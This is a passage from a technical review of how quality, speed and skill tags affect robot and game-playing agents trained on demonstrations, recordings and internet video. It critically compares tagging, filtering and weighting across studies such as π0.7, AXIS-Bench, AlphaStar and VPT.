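The researchers measured success rate and *throughput* (the number of successful attempts per hour). The table compares the final policies with the versions fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Data from practice | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
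| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; success above 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput fell after one round, then doubled after two; about 90% success at folding and at labeling |

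Failure rates roughly halved on the button-up shirt and espresso tasks, but most of the extra throughput must come from speed. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, for example, successes per attempt would rise by only an eighth, so doubling throughput would require about 1.8 times as many attempts per hour. One would expect this speedup from a value function that counts steps.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the tag, because the final policies had new data, expert corrections and updated tags that the versions they were compared with lacked. Amin and colleagues did not train an untagged policy on the same practice data or try filtering the data to keep only actions with a positive tag.

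Amin and colleagues compared the tag with two other methods on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same practice data. The methods were advantage-weighted regression, which also did badly in the toxicity experiments, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Advantage-weighted regression had a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly, and both methods struggled to improve on the policy trained only on demonstrations. This agrees with the text results, but both methods started from π0.6, a model pretrained without tags. Amin and colleagues also report that pretraining with the tag gives a better starting point for fine-tuning on demonstrations, so some of the gap may come from the pretraining.

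Another experiment tested whether practice could remove one fault. Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt on the table in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, and they counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. They say in the main text that this took no corrections or extra demonstrations, but in the appendix they list about 1,000 attempts by the robot alone and 658 with corrections for the same experiment. The result shows that the full method can remove a fault, but it is weak evidence that tags can do so without human help.

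The value function is based only on time and success, so a rough movement gets the positive tag if it saves time and the attempt still succeeds. People can penalize the roughness only through the success label, for which raters judged several aspects of quality. Spilling the coffee counts as a failure, for instance, but bad conduct that the raters miss would be rewarded if it saved time.

### Three descriptive tags in π0.7

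*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the advantage tag with a description of the episode so that one model of about 5 billion parameters could learn from good and poor demonstrations, failures, and recordings of earlier policies. A prompt might include "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false."

| Tag | What it describes | Where it comes from | Setting at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the episode, in bins of 500 steps | The recording | 15th percentile of episode length for the task |
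| Quality, from 1 to 5 | How well the robot did in the episode | Human annotators | 5 |
| Mistake, true or false | Whether the robot made a mistake in this segment | Human annotators | False |

Episodes of between 1,750 and 2,250 steps get the speed label 2,000, so at 50 steps per second each bin covers ten seconds. The policy sees at most six past images, one second apart, which gives it little information about how long an episode has been running. The speed tag therefore works as a request for a certain pace and doesn't count down during the episode, as the return target does in the Decision Transformer.

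The speed setting specifies an episode shorter than about 85% of those recorded. The data includes episodes this short, but it would not include any that beat the record time. But episode length is an outcome label, and an episode may be short because the shirt started out nearly flat. Specifying that length for a crumpled shirt might make the robot rush.

Ai and colleagues drop all three tags from 15% of the training examples and also drop each tag separately 5% of the time. If these choices are independent, about 73% of the examples keep all three. With the tags in place, they usually strengthen the effect with guidance weights of 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. Their formula starts from the tagged prediction, so these weights correspond to β = 2.3 to 3.2 on the scale used earlier, which is mostly stronger than the 1.5 to 2.5 that Amin and colleagues recommend.

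The quality and speed tags describe whole episodes, so they have the spilled-cup problem that an advantage tag partly avoids. Few episodes with a dropped shirt would have earned a 5, so most recoveries probably have lower scores. The mistake tag helps somewhat, because it can change back to "false" once the recovery begins. Ai and colleagues also argue that the poor data make the model more robust by exposing it to more situations.

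The prompt can also include a picture of what the scene should look like in a few seconds. A separate image model generates these pictures and receives the same tags as the policy. This resembles the pairing of a video model with an inverse dynamics model described at the start, where the demonstrator label belonged with the video model. Ai and colleagues note that such a picture makes predicting the action close to an inverse dynamics problem. The policy learned so much faster with these pictures that the team included them in only 25% of the examples.

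### Tests without the tags

π0.7 matched the specialized π*0.6 policies on the four tasks in the table of practice results, and its throughput was higher on the button-up shirt and the boxes. One reason is that it trained on their recordings. In the announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company describes this as distilling the specialists' experience into one model by means of the tags. A request for high speed and quality selects the kind of behavior that the specialists had learned through practice.

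Ai and colleagues then trained two reduced versions of the model, one without the speed, quality and mistake tags, and one with the tags but without recordings of robots acting on their own during evaluations. Leaving out those recordings removed the specialists' data along with a lot of poor behavior. Both versions did worse than the full model on all four tasks, and the gap was largest in throughput. The speed tag would explain that pattern, but Ai and colleagues removed all three at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered most.

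The most informative experiment for choosing between tagging and filtering is a scaling test on folding T-shirts and shorts. Annotators rated the human demonstrations for speed and fold quality, and Ai and colleagues made four datasets from the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. They trained two models from scratch on each dataset, one with tags and one without.

The tagged models kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, while the untagged models could get worse. Filtering means training an untagged model on only the best 30% of the data, so a tagged model trained on everything uses more than three times as much. This result supports Korbak and colleagues' argument for keeping bad data in training under a tag that nobody requests.

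However, Ai and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by speed and quality, the same properties the tags described, so the data got worse in exactly the way the tags recorded. Elsewhere, poor data may differ from good data in ways that no tag captures, and a tagged model would then have to average over those differences just as an untagged one does. The test also covered a single task, with one model for each of the eight conditions, so there were no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

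The demonstrators were trained operators, so even the worst 20% of the data came from people trying to fold the shirt properly. Internet video contains a much wider range of behavior. That variation could make tags more useful, because it would harm untagged models more, or less useful, if the annotators' scale cannot cover it.

### What the company's tests can and can't show

A developer is well placed to run this kind of ablation because it can train the same large model with and without tags and hold everything else fixed. If the model gets worse without tags, the tags helped in that training recipe. This is much weaker evidence that tagging is the best recipe, because the untagged model in the main ablation learned from a mixture that the company had assembled with tags in mind. A team that expected to train without tags would probably have filtered its data more strictly, as the scaling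 test suggests it should.

The company also chose the tasks, and the success rates depend on human scoring. Neither paper reports whether the scorers knew which model they were watching. Most of the robot data are the company's own, so outsiders can't repeat the ablations. Independent researchers have tested similar tags on smaller models, where comparisons are easier to control.

The experiments show that training and running π0.7 with tags improves its performance, but they do not show how precisely the tags control that performance. Ai and colleagues requested quality 5 and no mistakes for every reported result. They did not request quality 2 to see whether the robot would do worse, or run the tagged model without its tags, although tag dropout would have allowed it. In Cui and colleagues' text experiments, the benefit disappeared when the model did not receive the label. It is unknown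 whether π0.7 behaves the same way.

The tag ablations used only tasks from the training data, so it is also unclear whether tags help on new ones. Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. However, it is uncertain which tasks count as unfamiliar. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* examined one of Physical Intelligence's main examples, in which π0.7 puts a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coaches it step by step. The company had identified a few related episodes in its training data and called them quite different from the test, but The Decoder points out that one of them shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside.

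Ai and colleagues' best evidence that a tag can carry over to a new body comes from a larger two-armed robot, for which they had no recordings of laundry folding. With tags and generated pictures in the prompt, π0.7 folded shirts on it with an 80% success rate. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with that robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model had presumably learned what quality 5 means for folding from smaller robots, and it used a different grip that suited the larger arms. But the test had no untagged version, so the tags' contribution is unknown. Both robots also had two arms and simple grippers, so they differ less from each other than a gripper does from a human hand.

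### Human video and the source of the tags

The training mixture for π0.7 included *egocentric* video, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. This is the part of the data closest to internet video of people, but Ai and colleagues do not say whether it carried speed, quality or mistake tags. They define the mistake tag in terms of mistakes by the robot, which suggests that they designed it for robot data. They used some of the human video to train the image model, choosing clips with careful descriptions of each step. π0.7 therefore shows that human video can be mixed with tagged robot data, but it provides no evidence that a skill tag on a person in a video will steer a robot.

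The tags depended on conditions that internet video rarely meets. The company knew what each robot was trying to do and when each attempt began and ended, and people labeled the result. It also recorded the robot's actions and chose where to put the cameras. A speed tag needs a known start and finish, but an edited video may omit them or be sped up. The advantage tag needs successes and failures from the same task, but people may post only the attempts that worked.

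Annotators could still score people in video for quality, as they scored the robots, but they would lack the time limits and written success criteria that made a good attempt at folding a shirt fairly easy to recognize.

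## Matched comparisons of tagging, filtering and weighting robot data

A fair comparison of tagging with its alternatives must use the same data, labels and training budget for every method. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on three vision-language-action models: π0.5, an openly released predecessor of π*0.6; SmolVLA, a small open model; and X-VLA. Their benchmark, AXIS-Bench, contains 5,000 demonstrations (about 35 hours) by many people who remotely controlled a simulated robot arm and often hesitated or took detours.

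The researchers pretrained each model on these demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks, such as putting one object inside another. They tested each configuration in 1,200 trials, using 50 starting layouts per task.

### From progress to five quality labels

The simulator records the position of every object, so the researchers could compute quality without a human judge. Their first score is

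r = 0.8p + 0.2c

where p is the object's progress toward its goal and c is how close the gripper is to the object, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching for the object can add at most 0.2 to this score. The second, "approach-aware" score gives up to 0.5 for reaching, rises to 0.6 at the first lasting contact, and gives up to 0.4 for progress after that.

Yan and colleagues turned each score into two kinds of label. A *chunk* label, given to a short run of actions, is the change in the score over ten frames, about two thirds of a second. An *episode* label is the share of moments in a demonstration when the score rose over the next ten frames. Because the episode label ignores the size of each rise, a slow, steady operator can get the same label as a fast, steady one. For conditioning, they ranked all the labels, split them into five equal groups, and added a tag from "Quality: 1" to "Quality: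 5" to the instruction, as in π0.7.

To check the scores, three people marked the unproductive stretches in 50 demonstrations. The rank correlation with their judgments was 0.61 for the first score and 0.53 for the approach-aware score, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The main result depends on the approach-aware score, which agreed slightly less well with people, though 50 demonstrations are too few to be confident that this difference is real.

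### Three uses of the same labels

For weighting, Yan and colleagues multiplied the training loss on each chunk by exp(10Δ), where Δ is the change in the score, and capped this multiplier at 2. A chunk that leaves the score unchanged gets a weight of 1, and one that raises it by 0.07 gets a weight of about 2. For filtering, they kept the best half of the data and repeated it to fill the training budget. For conditioning, they kept all the data, dropped the tag from about 19% of the examples, and requested quality 5 in the tests.

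The table shows success rates with approach-aware episode tags.

| Model | No pretraining on the 5,000 demonstrations | Plain cloning | Conditioning | Relative gain over plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.83% | 57.42% | 58.00% | 1% |
| SmolVLA | 2.50% | 5.08% | 8.83% | 74% |
| X-VLA | 6.17% | 25.75% | 27.83% | 8% |

Conditioning beat plain cloning for all three models, but by only 7, 45 and 25 successes in 1,200 trials. SmolVLA's 74% relative gain looks large because plain cloning rarely succeeded. For π0.5 and X-VLA, the pretraining data mattered far more than the tags.

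No method was best for every model. The researchers tested each method with both scores and both kinds of label, for four settings in total. On average, conditioning and weighting did about equally well for π0.5, and both beat filtering. Conditioning was best for SmolVLA. For X-VLA, filtering beat conditioning in all four settings, and weighting also beat conditioning on average.

Filtering could help for reasons other than quality, so Yan and colleagues also trained SmolVLA and X-VLA on a random half of the data. Filtering by the approach-aware score beat the random half by 1.1 to 5.8 points. Filtering chunks by the first score did 3.2 points better than the random half for SmolVLA but 3.0 points worse for X-VLA.

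### Whole episodes or short chunks

Conditioning worked better with episode labels than with chunk labels in five of six comparisons. With the approach-aware score, episode labels did better by 3.5 points for π0.5, 2.9 for SmolVLA and 2.0 for X-VLA. By subtraction, π0.5 conditioned on chunk labels scored 54.5%, about three points below plain cloning, and X-VLA scored almost exactly its plain-cloning rate. Filtering tended to work better with chunk labels, which won four of six comparisons and tied one.

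Yan and colleagues suggest that an episode label gives the policy a consistent signal about the operator's overall manner, while filtering by chunk can keep the good parts of a poor episode. For X-VLA, randomly selected chunks also beat randomly selected whole episodes by 3.6 points. Some of the advantage of filtering by chunk may therefore come from variety, since half the chunks can include parts of nearly every demonstration.

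Chunk tags may be weak in AXIS-Bench because they measure raw progress, which also depends on the stage of the task. Closing the gripper carefully around an object adds little to the score, however well the operator does it. A policy that always receives "Quality: 5" may therefore be asked for fast progress at moments when a good operator would make little. Labels on short segments have worked better elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues found that labels on sentences worked better than labels on documents. The advantage tag in π*0.6 also applies to a short run of actions, but advantage is measured relative to the situation.

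Yan and colleagues concede that their progress labels may also undervalue preparation and recovery, which bring little immediate progress. A tag based on such labels could give an episode a lower rating because the operator repaired a mistake in it.

### Repeated runs and a real robot

Small gains like these could come from chance, so the researchers trained the main configurations three times with different random seeds. Conditioning with approach-aware episode tags beat plain cloning in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. The average gain over plain cloning was 3.9% for π0.5 (standard deviation 5.8), 23.4% for SmolVLA (45.4) and 5.6% for X-VLA (5.4). SmolVLA's 74% gain came from its first run, so its other two runs must have averaged slightly below plain cloning.

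The preferences for episode tags and chunk filters held on average across the nine runs but reversed for π0.5, which had by far the highest success rate of the three models. Conditioning also did worse than plain cloning for π0.5 when the pretraining set was cut to 1,000 or 2,500 demonstrations.

They then tried ten tasks on a real robot arm, using π0.5 and 25 real demonstrations per task. Without pretraining in simulation, the policy succeeded in 9.6% of 240 trials. Pretraining on 19,250 simulated demonstrations, redrawn to match the real workspace, raised this to 31.7%. Adding episode tags gave 32.5%, or two more successes in 240 trials. With tags, five tasks improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. This test did not include filtering or weighting.

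### Keeping the tag through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning might erase the effect of tags that a model learned in pretraining. Yan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning with and without the tag "Quality: 5" on every demonstration, then running each policy with and without it. The table gives success rates for the two models where tagging made the most difference. Some of these rates are sums of a reported rate and a reported difference.

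| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Tag in the tests | SmolVLA | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | No | 5.08% | 25.75% |
| Plain | Quality: 5 | Yes | 5.92% | 27.50% |
| Tagged | Plain | No | 6.25% | 24.33% |
| Tagged | Plain | Yes | 3.83% | 25.67% |
| Tagged | Quality: 5 | No | 6.92% | 28.33% |
| Tagged | Quality: 5 | Yes | 8.83% | 27.83% |

After tagged pretraining, fine-tuning with the tag beat fine-tuning without it, whether or not the tests used the tag. The same was true for π0.5, but the difference was less than a point. Over the three training runs, the constant tag did better in 15 of 18 comparisons. Every fine-tuning demonstration carried the same tag, so the tag didn't indicate which ones were better. The researchers hypothesize that keeping the pretraining format helps the policy retain its learned response to the tag.

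The table also shows that tagged pretraining contributed little to X-VLA's result. With plain pretraining and the constant tag in fine-tuning, X-VLA reached 27.50%, a third of a percentage point below the full method. Most of the gain seems to have come from a string that carried no information. Similarly, in the *Beyond URLs* text experiments, putting five identical tokens in front of every document recovered part of the benefit.

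Setting the tag during the tests had mixed effects. It lowered SmolVLA's score by 2.4 points after plain fine-tuning and raised it by 1.9 after tagged fine-tuning. It raised X-VLA's score by 1.3 points after plain fine-tuning and lowered it by 0.5 after tagged fine-tuning. In the repeated runs, X-VLA always did better without the tag after tagged fine-tuning, while the tag helped SmolVLA in one run and hurt it in two. A developer can't assume that requesting the top grade will produce the best behavior, even in a model trained on the grades.

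### When a policy ignores its label

One possible reason is that the policy barely uses the label. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) compared filtering, weighting and conditioning across 26 simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and the same value function supplying the advantages. The average success rate was 45% with filtering, 44% with weighting and 49% with conditioning on a numerical advantage. Conditioning had the highest average in five of the seven task groups, though often by a small margin, and filtering was narrowly best in the other two.

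They then tested how conditioned policies respond to the label on 20 tasks. Changing the requested advantage from low to high altered the policy's actions by less than half as much as changing the random noise that the policy starts from. Changing the requested advantage also made no real difference to success. The training data usually contain only one action for each situation, so the policy gets little direct evidence of how its action should change with the label, and it can fit the data almost as well without using the label.

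Zhou and Levine addressed this in two ways. They trained an ordinary unlabeled policy and had the conditioned part learn only a correction to it. They also drew seven more actions per situation from the unlabeled policy and used the value function to give each one an advantage label. This gave the conditioned part examples of better and worse actions in the same situation.

The method also changes the guidance. When the label is a number, ordinary guidance pushes the policy toward actions with exactly the requested advantage and away from both better and worse ones. The modified guidance instead amplifies the difference between requesting a high advantage and requesting a low one. With all three changes, success averaged 71% over the 26 tasks. The gain depends on a value function that can judge actions nobody took, which is a stronger requirement than scoring recorded ones.

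In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in vision-language-action models and distinguished it from the problem of getting the label right. They trained policies on 100 clean demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately made errors, retried and then succeeded. The tasks were stacking bowls and hanging a key on a hook, each on a different robot, with 30 trials per policy.

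To estimate labels, they trained a classifier on pairs of frames from clean demonstrations. A pair was positive if the second frame came more than 30 frames after the first, and negative otherwise. They then applied the classifier to frames 50 apart in the mixed data to predict whether the robot had made a normal amount of progress. This avoids the subtraction and threshold that Amin and colleagues use, where small errors can flip the label.

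To make the policy respond to the label, Wang and colleagues moved the label from the text instruction to the part of the model that produces actions. Each layer in that part already receives a signal for the current step in refining noise into an action. They added the label to that signal, so it adjusts the computation in every layer.

| Training data and labels | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations, no labels | 47% | 7% |
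| Clean and retry demonstrations, no labels | 50% | 3% |
| Thresholded value estimates, label in the instruction | 50% | 27% |
| Classifier, label in the instruction | 70% | 40% |
| Classifier, label in every action layer | 90% | 57% |

The retry demonstrations barely helped a policy without labels, while labeled policies did better in all but one case. Both changes seem to help, but 30 trials leave wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 97% for the 90% result on bowls and 52% to 83% for the 70% result, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that each change improves success independently. Finer labels did not help. With the label in the instruction, three or four classes did slightly worse than two on bowls and much worse on the key.

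Yan and colleagues put their tags in the text instruction, which was the weakest of the routes into the policy that Wang and colleagues tested. The comparison by Yan and colleagues may therefore underestimate what conditioning can do with a better route.

### Filtering with the same labels

Wang and colleagues also compared conditioning with filtering on a third robot, which had to open a wardrobe door. They ran 50 trials per policy and used the same classifier for both methods. Training on all the data without labels gave 34% success, filtering out the frames that the classifier marked negative gave 76%, and conditioning on the labels gave 86%. The filter removed only 5.7% of the frames, so a small amount of bad data caused most of the failures. Conditioning succeeded in five more trials than filtering, which could be chance, although its successful attempts were also faster, averaging 43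 seconds against 51.

A third policy used the value-based labels of Amin and colleagues with the improved route into the action layers. It reached 64%, less than filtering with the better labels did. In this test, label quality mattered at least as much as the choice between filtering and conditioning.

*SimPT* (2026) also suggests that label quality matters. It describes a value model that overfits because it labels the same recordings it trained on. Having each value model label only recordings it had not seen, then smoothing its estimates over time, raised success at plugging in a network cable from 18 to 24 of 25 attempts, including all 18 cases that the original policy solved.

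*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports the least favorable result for tags. The task was to move a chess king between two named squares with a robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 1,000 attempts by an earlier policy that succeeded about a third of the time, then tested each version in 1,000 simulated trials. Cloning the demonstrations alone gave 30% success. Adding only the successful attempts gave 33%, and adding all the attempts with tags gave 30% to 31%, depending on how the tags were computed. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so neither addition clearly improved on the demonstrations alone.

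Unlike the tests of π0.7, this experiment also prompted the policy for bad behavior. The policy with simple success and failure tags succeeded 30% of the time with the positive tag, 26% with no tag and 24% with the negative tag. Changing the tag therefore changed the success rate, but the positive tag only brought the policy back to the level of cloning the demonstrations alone. Success was 31% with moderate guidance and 23% with stronger guidance.

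Kripner and Straka left out two parts of the original method, tagged pretraining and human corrections, and trained each configuration only once.

### How the results compare with text

In Korbak and colleagues' language-model experiments, conditioning usually gave the best trade-off between avoiding undesirable text and keeping a model capable. The robot studies here measure only task success, which corresponds to capability. None tested whether tags reduce objectionable behavior, which is where conditioning did best in text. Conditioning had no clear lead in capability in text either, since filtering matched or beat it at writing working code, so the robot results contradict the text results less than they first appear to.

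The methods also differ in how strictly they select. Filtering in AXIS-Bench kept the best half of the data, while conditioning on "Quality: 5" targeted the best fifth. A filter that strict would leave only 1,000 demonstrations. Conditioning may have beaten filtering for π0.5 because it kept all the data, but filtering did better for X-VLA with half the data, and Yan and colleagues say that further controls are needed to test the explanation. The three models also started from different pretraining, and only the action-producing part of SmolVLA was trained, so the benchmark can't show why the methods ranked differently across models.

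Another likely factor is how much the data varies in quality. The AXIS-Bench demonstrations had only ordinary faults, such as hesitation and detours, so the good and bad ones may have differed too little for tags to help much. The text experiments with quality scores on FineWeb-Edu had a similar problem, because an earlier filter had removed the worst documents. In the wardrobe test, where the operators made errors on purpose, both filtering and conditioning more than doubled the success rate.

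Developers can combine these methods. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an entry that won the online round of a robot competition, used both advantage tags and weighting. It applied the weights through sampling, drawing the best frames about 55 times as often as the worst during training. The competition result doesn't show how much each method contributed, but combining them makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Weighting, for example, changes what the policy learns even if the policy ignores its tag.

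## Agents pretrained on recordings and internet video

In the robot experiments, people recorded demonstrations to train a policy. Video game recordings are made for other reasons, but there are far more of them, and they come from players of every skill level. A few games store each player's actions and rating with the match, but most recordings are plain video and include neither.

### Player ratings in StarCraft

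StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Its publisher, Blizzard, gives ranked players a skill rating similar to a chess Elo. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) describes how DeepMind first trained its agent AlphaStar to imitate players' actions in 971,000 replays by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. DeepMind then fine-tuned the agent on about 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200.

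On Blizzard's online ladder, this supervised agent earned an average rating of 3,699. That was higher than 84% of players but close to the lowest in its training data, even though it had been fine-tuned on excellent players. Drift probably explains much of the gap between the agent and the players it imitated, since opponents punish each small error. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, mostly against other versions of itself, the final agent was rated above 99.8% of players.

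The 2019 agent had a strategy label that listed the first 20 buildings and units a player built, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The researchers dropped the label from 10% of the cloning examples, and the agent played on the ladder without it. In a smaller test, adding the label to reinforcement learning raised the agent's Elo from 1,400 to 1,540, which implies winning about 69% of games against the version without the label. But the agent was also rewarded for following the labeled strategy, so the gain isn't due to conditioning alone.

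DeepMind's later benchmark, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), trains an improved version of the 2019 architecture only on recorded games. During training, the policy receives the rating of the player whose game it is learning from. When the policy plays, the researchers set the rating to its highest value. They liken this to conditioning on returns, with the rating as the return.

The researchers also tried using the result of each game as a label. The agent conditioned on winning played no differently and seemed to ignore the label. They attribute this to unpredictable opponents and the lack of stitching, both known problems for return conditioning. They also observe that the winner of a game between two weak players would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals, which may matter as much. Matchmaking pairs players of similar strength, so about half of the players at every level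 win. Most actions are therefore followed by a win about equally often, and conditioning on a win hardly changes the action probabilities.

The team compared ways of using the ratings to select data. Each row shows one agent's win rate against a strong built-in computer opponent.

| Players in the main training data | Episodes | Fine-tuning data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | None | 84% |
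| Rated above 6,000 | 64,894 | None | 65% |
| Rated above 6,000, winners only | 32,447 | None | 51% |
| Rated above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | 21,836 episodes by winners rated above 6,200 | 89% |

Strict filtering did badly because it left at most 2.3% of the episodes. In a separate test, training on a tenth of the data came close to the result from all of it, and smaller shares did much worse. Training on everything and then on the best games worked better than doing either alone.

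All of these agents had the same architecture, including the rating input. The 84% agent was already conditioned on the highest rating when it played, yet fine-tuning on top games still added five points. Evidently, conditioning on the rating had not captured everything the agent could learn from those games. The researchers say that cloning, even with the rating, learns a smoothed version of all the policies in the data. Methods that also learned from wins and losses did better, with Elo scores of up to 1,578 against 1,380 for cloning.

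However, the researchers report no results for an agent without the rating input and no test of their agent at a low rating, so how much the input contributes is unknown. They also trained only one agent per setting. These gaps are unfortunate because few datasets combine accurate skill labels with true actions at this scale. The input could well have mattered, because most of the agents had no memory and so couldn't judge their own standard of play from earlier moves, though the state of their base gave some indication. The researchers left memory out of most agents because adding one common kind lowered the win rate from 84% to 70%.

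### Minecraft videos chosen by keyword

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained the Minecraft agent VPT on videos that had neither ratings nor recorded actions. They searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "minecraft survival for noobs", then rejected videos whose title or description contained words such as "multiplayer" or "timelapse". This left about 270,000 hours.

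Baker and colleagues then paid five crowd workers to sort 8,800 frames into three groups: the game's survival mode with a clear screen, survival mode with additions such as a channel logo or a webcam picture, and everything else. They trained a classifier on these frames and ran it on three frames per second of every video. They kept clear stretches of at least five seconds from videos in which at least 80% of the frames were clear, which left about 70,000 hours.

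No step in this process measured how well anyone played. Footage of a player walking into lava passes the filter if the screen is clear of overlays. The filter may have accidentally favored less skilled players, because established channels with practiced players seem most likely to show logos and webcams. The search phrases also favor guides for beginners, where the player may be an expert or a beginner.

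The videos had no labels for players' conduct either. Leaving out multiplayer videos removes most of the people a player could treat well or badly. Baker and colleagues note that players could still spell out offensive messages in blocks and that the agent could learn to do so, but they expected this to be too rare for the agent to reproduce. That is reasonable for an agent that samples from the whole mixture of training videos, but conditioning on a tag that happened to correlate with such behavior could make it more common.

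To infer the missing actions, they trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of play by contractors, recorded along with their key presses and mouse movements. On other contractor recordings, the model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. They then trained a model with half a billion parameters to imitate the inferred actions.

### Correcting the prior after pretraining

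The pretrained agent could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. A crafting table is one of the first things a player needs. Unskilled players in the data may explain some of this gap, but the players' goals probably explain more, and a skill tag would not correct for those. An expert halfway through building a castle, for example, has no reason to make another table.

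Baker and colleagues instead fine-tuned the agent on narrower data. One set was about 3,000 hours taken from the first five minutes of videos with descriptions such as "let's play episode 1". It raised the number of crafting tables the agent made by a factor of 2.5. The other set was 420 hours of contractors building a simple house, recorded for about $8,000. It raised the number by a factor of 213, and the agent began to make stone tools. If the baseline is the same 0.19 tables an hour, the agent made about 40 an hour, seven times the contractors' rate. In that case the count measures how often the agent does early-game things, not how well it plays.

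Reinforcement learning further corrected the pretrained agent's behavior. The agent received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes to make. In ten-minute episodes, the best agent made an iron pickaxe more than 80% of the time, found diamonds almost 20% of the time and made the diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time. The rates for human contractors with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%. An agent that started reinforcement learning without pretraining received almost no reward.

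The agent needed skills that the pretrained agent rarely used. While it learned to chop wood, a penalty kept its behavior close to that of the pretrained agent. Without the penalty, it never got past crafting tables, probably because it forgot skills it had not yet had a chance to use, such as working with a furnace. This is a reason to pretrain on broad data, similar to the reason for keeping bad text in a language model's corpus. However, the method depends on having a reward, and a program that recognizes careful driving would be much harder to write than one that counts pickaxes.

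### Captions as labels

The one label Baker and colleagues tried came from the players' own commentary. People who post Minecraft videos often say what they are about to do, and about 17,000 hours of the videos had closed captions. The researchers cut these into 30-second chunks and gave every frame in a chunk the same text, made up of the captions from those 30 seconds plus the line before and the line after. A separate language model turned the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small network added the result to the agent's internal activity at every frame. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained 220-million-parameter agent this way for four passes over the data.

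They then gave the agent one of seven sentences, such as "I'm going to collect seeds", and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each. Sentences about exploring or finding water made it travel significantly farther from its starting point. The sentences about seeds, wood and dirt each made it collect more of the item named.

The other requests failed. When asked to make a house, the agent made no visible progress toward one. The researchers could not get it to gather flowers or hunt. When they opened a crafting window and asked for a particular item, the request had no significant effect on what the agent made. An agent asked for a wooden pickaxe often made a stone one, which is a stronger tool, if it had the materials. Baker and colleagues conclude that the steering is too weak to be useful in practice.

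This pattern fits the earlier point that a label helps training only as far as it adds information to the context. In an open field, a player might dig, chop or wander off, so the caption helps predict what comes next. With stone in the inventory and a crafting window open, nearly every player makes the stone tool, so a model that ignores the caption can predict the next actions almost as well. The problem with rare activities is different, because the model sees few examples that connect the words with the behavior.

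The design may also have limited the effect. Captions report what a player says, which may come long before the action or have nothing to do with it. The model received text only during a short fine-tuning stage, and Korbak and colleagues found that labels introduced late in training worked less well than labels present from the start. The researchers also don't mention using guidance to amplify the caption's influence.

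All seven sentences stated a goal, and none described the speaker as a beginner or an expert, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about skill. But it shows that labels from internet video can change an agent's behavior without human annotation, at least for common activities.

### From one game to many

*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach from Minecraft to desktop games in general and used the result to train robots. Fourteen annotators recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games. The researchers trained a single inverse dynamics model for all games on this and other recorded play, then used it to infer the actions in 1,055 hours of YouTube videos of 20 games. They chose long videos with permissive licenses and checked the inferred actions for consistency. They describe no labeling or filtering by player skill, and they deliberately left in menus and map screens.

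They then pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on the games, fine-tuned it on robot tasks and compared it with the same model trained without the games. The table gives success rates.

| Pretraining on games | Simulated manipulation (LIBERO) | Simulated manipulation (Meta-World) | Real robot arm | Simulated navigation (CANVAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 19.9% | 70% | 75.3% |
| 259 hours of recorded play | 96.6% | 25.0% | 80% | 75.3% |
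| Recorded play plus YouTube videos | 92.2% | 24.8% | 80% | 83.3% |

Adding the YouTube videos made the dataset five times as large. The extra data improved navigation, hurt performance on one manipulation benchmark and made no real difference on the others. Choi and colleagues suggest that manipulation needs precise supervision, while navigation benefits from varied examples of high-level planning.

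The YouTube videos differ from the recorded play in at least two ways. Strangers made them, and a model inferred the actions. Either difference could explain the loss on LIBERO. Training on the recorded play twice, once with the true actions and once with inferred ones, would show how much inferring the actions hurts performance. If the effect were small, the difference in players would be the next explanation to examine.

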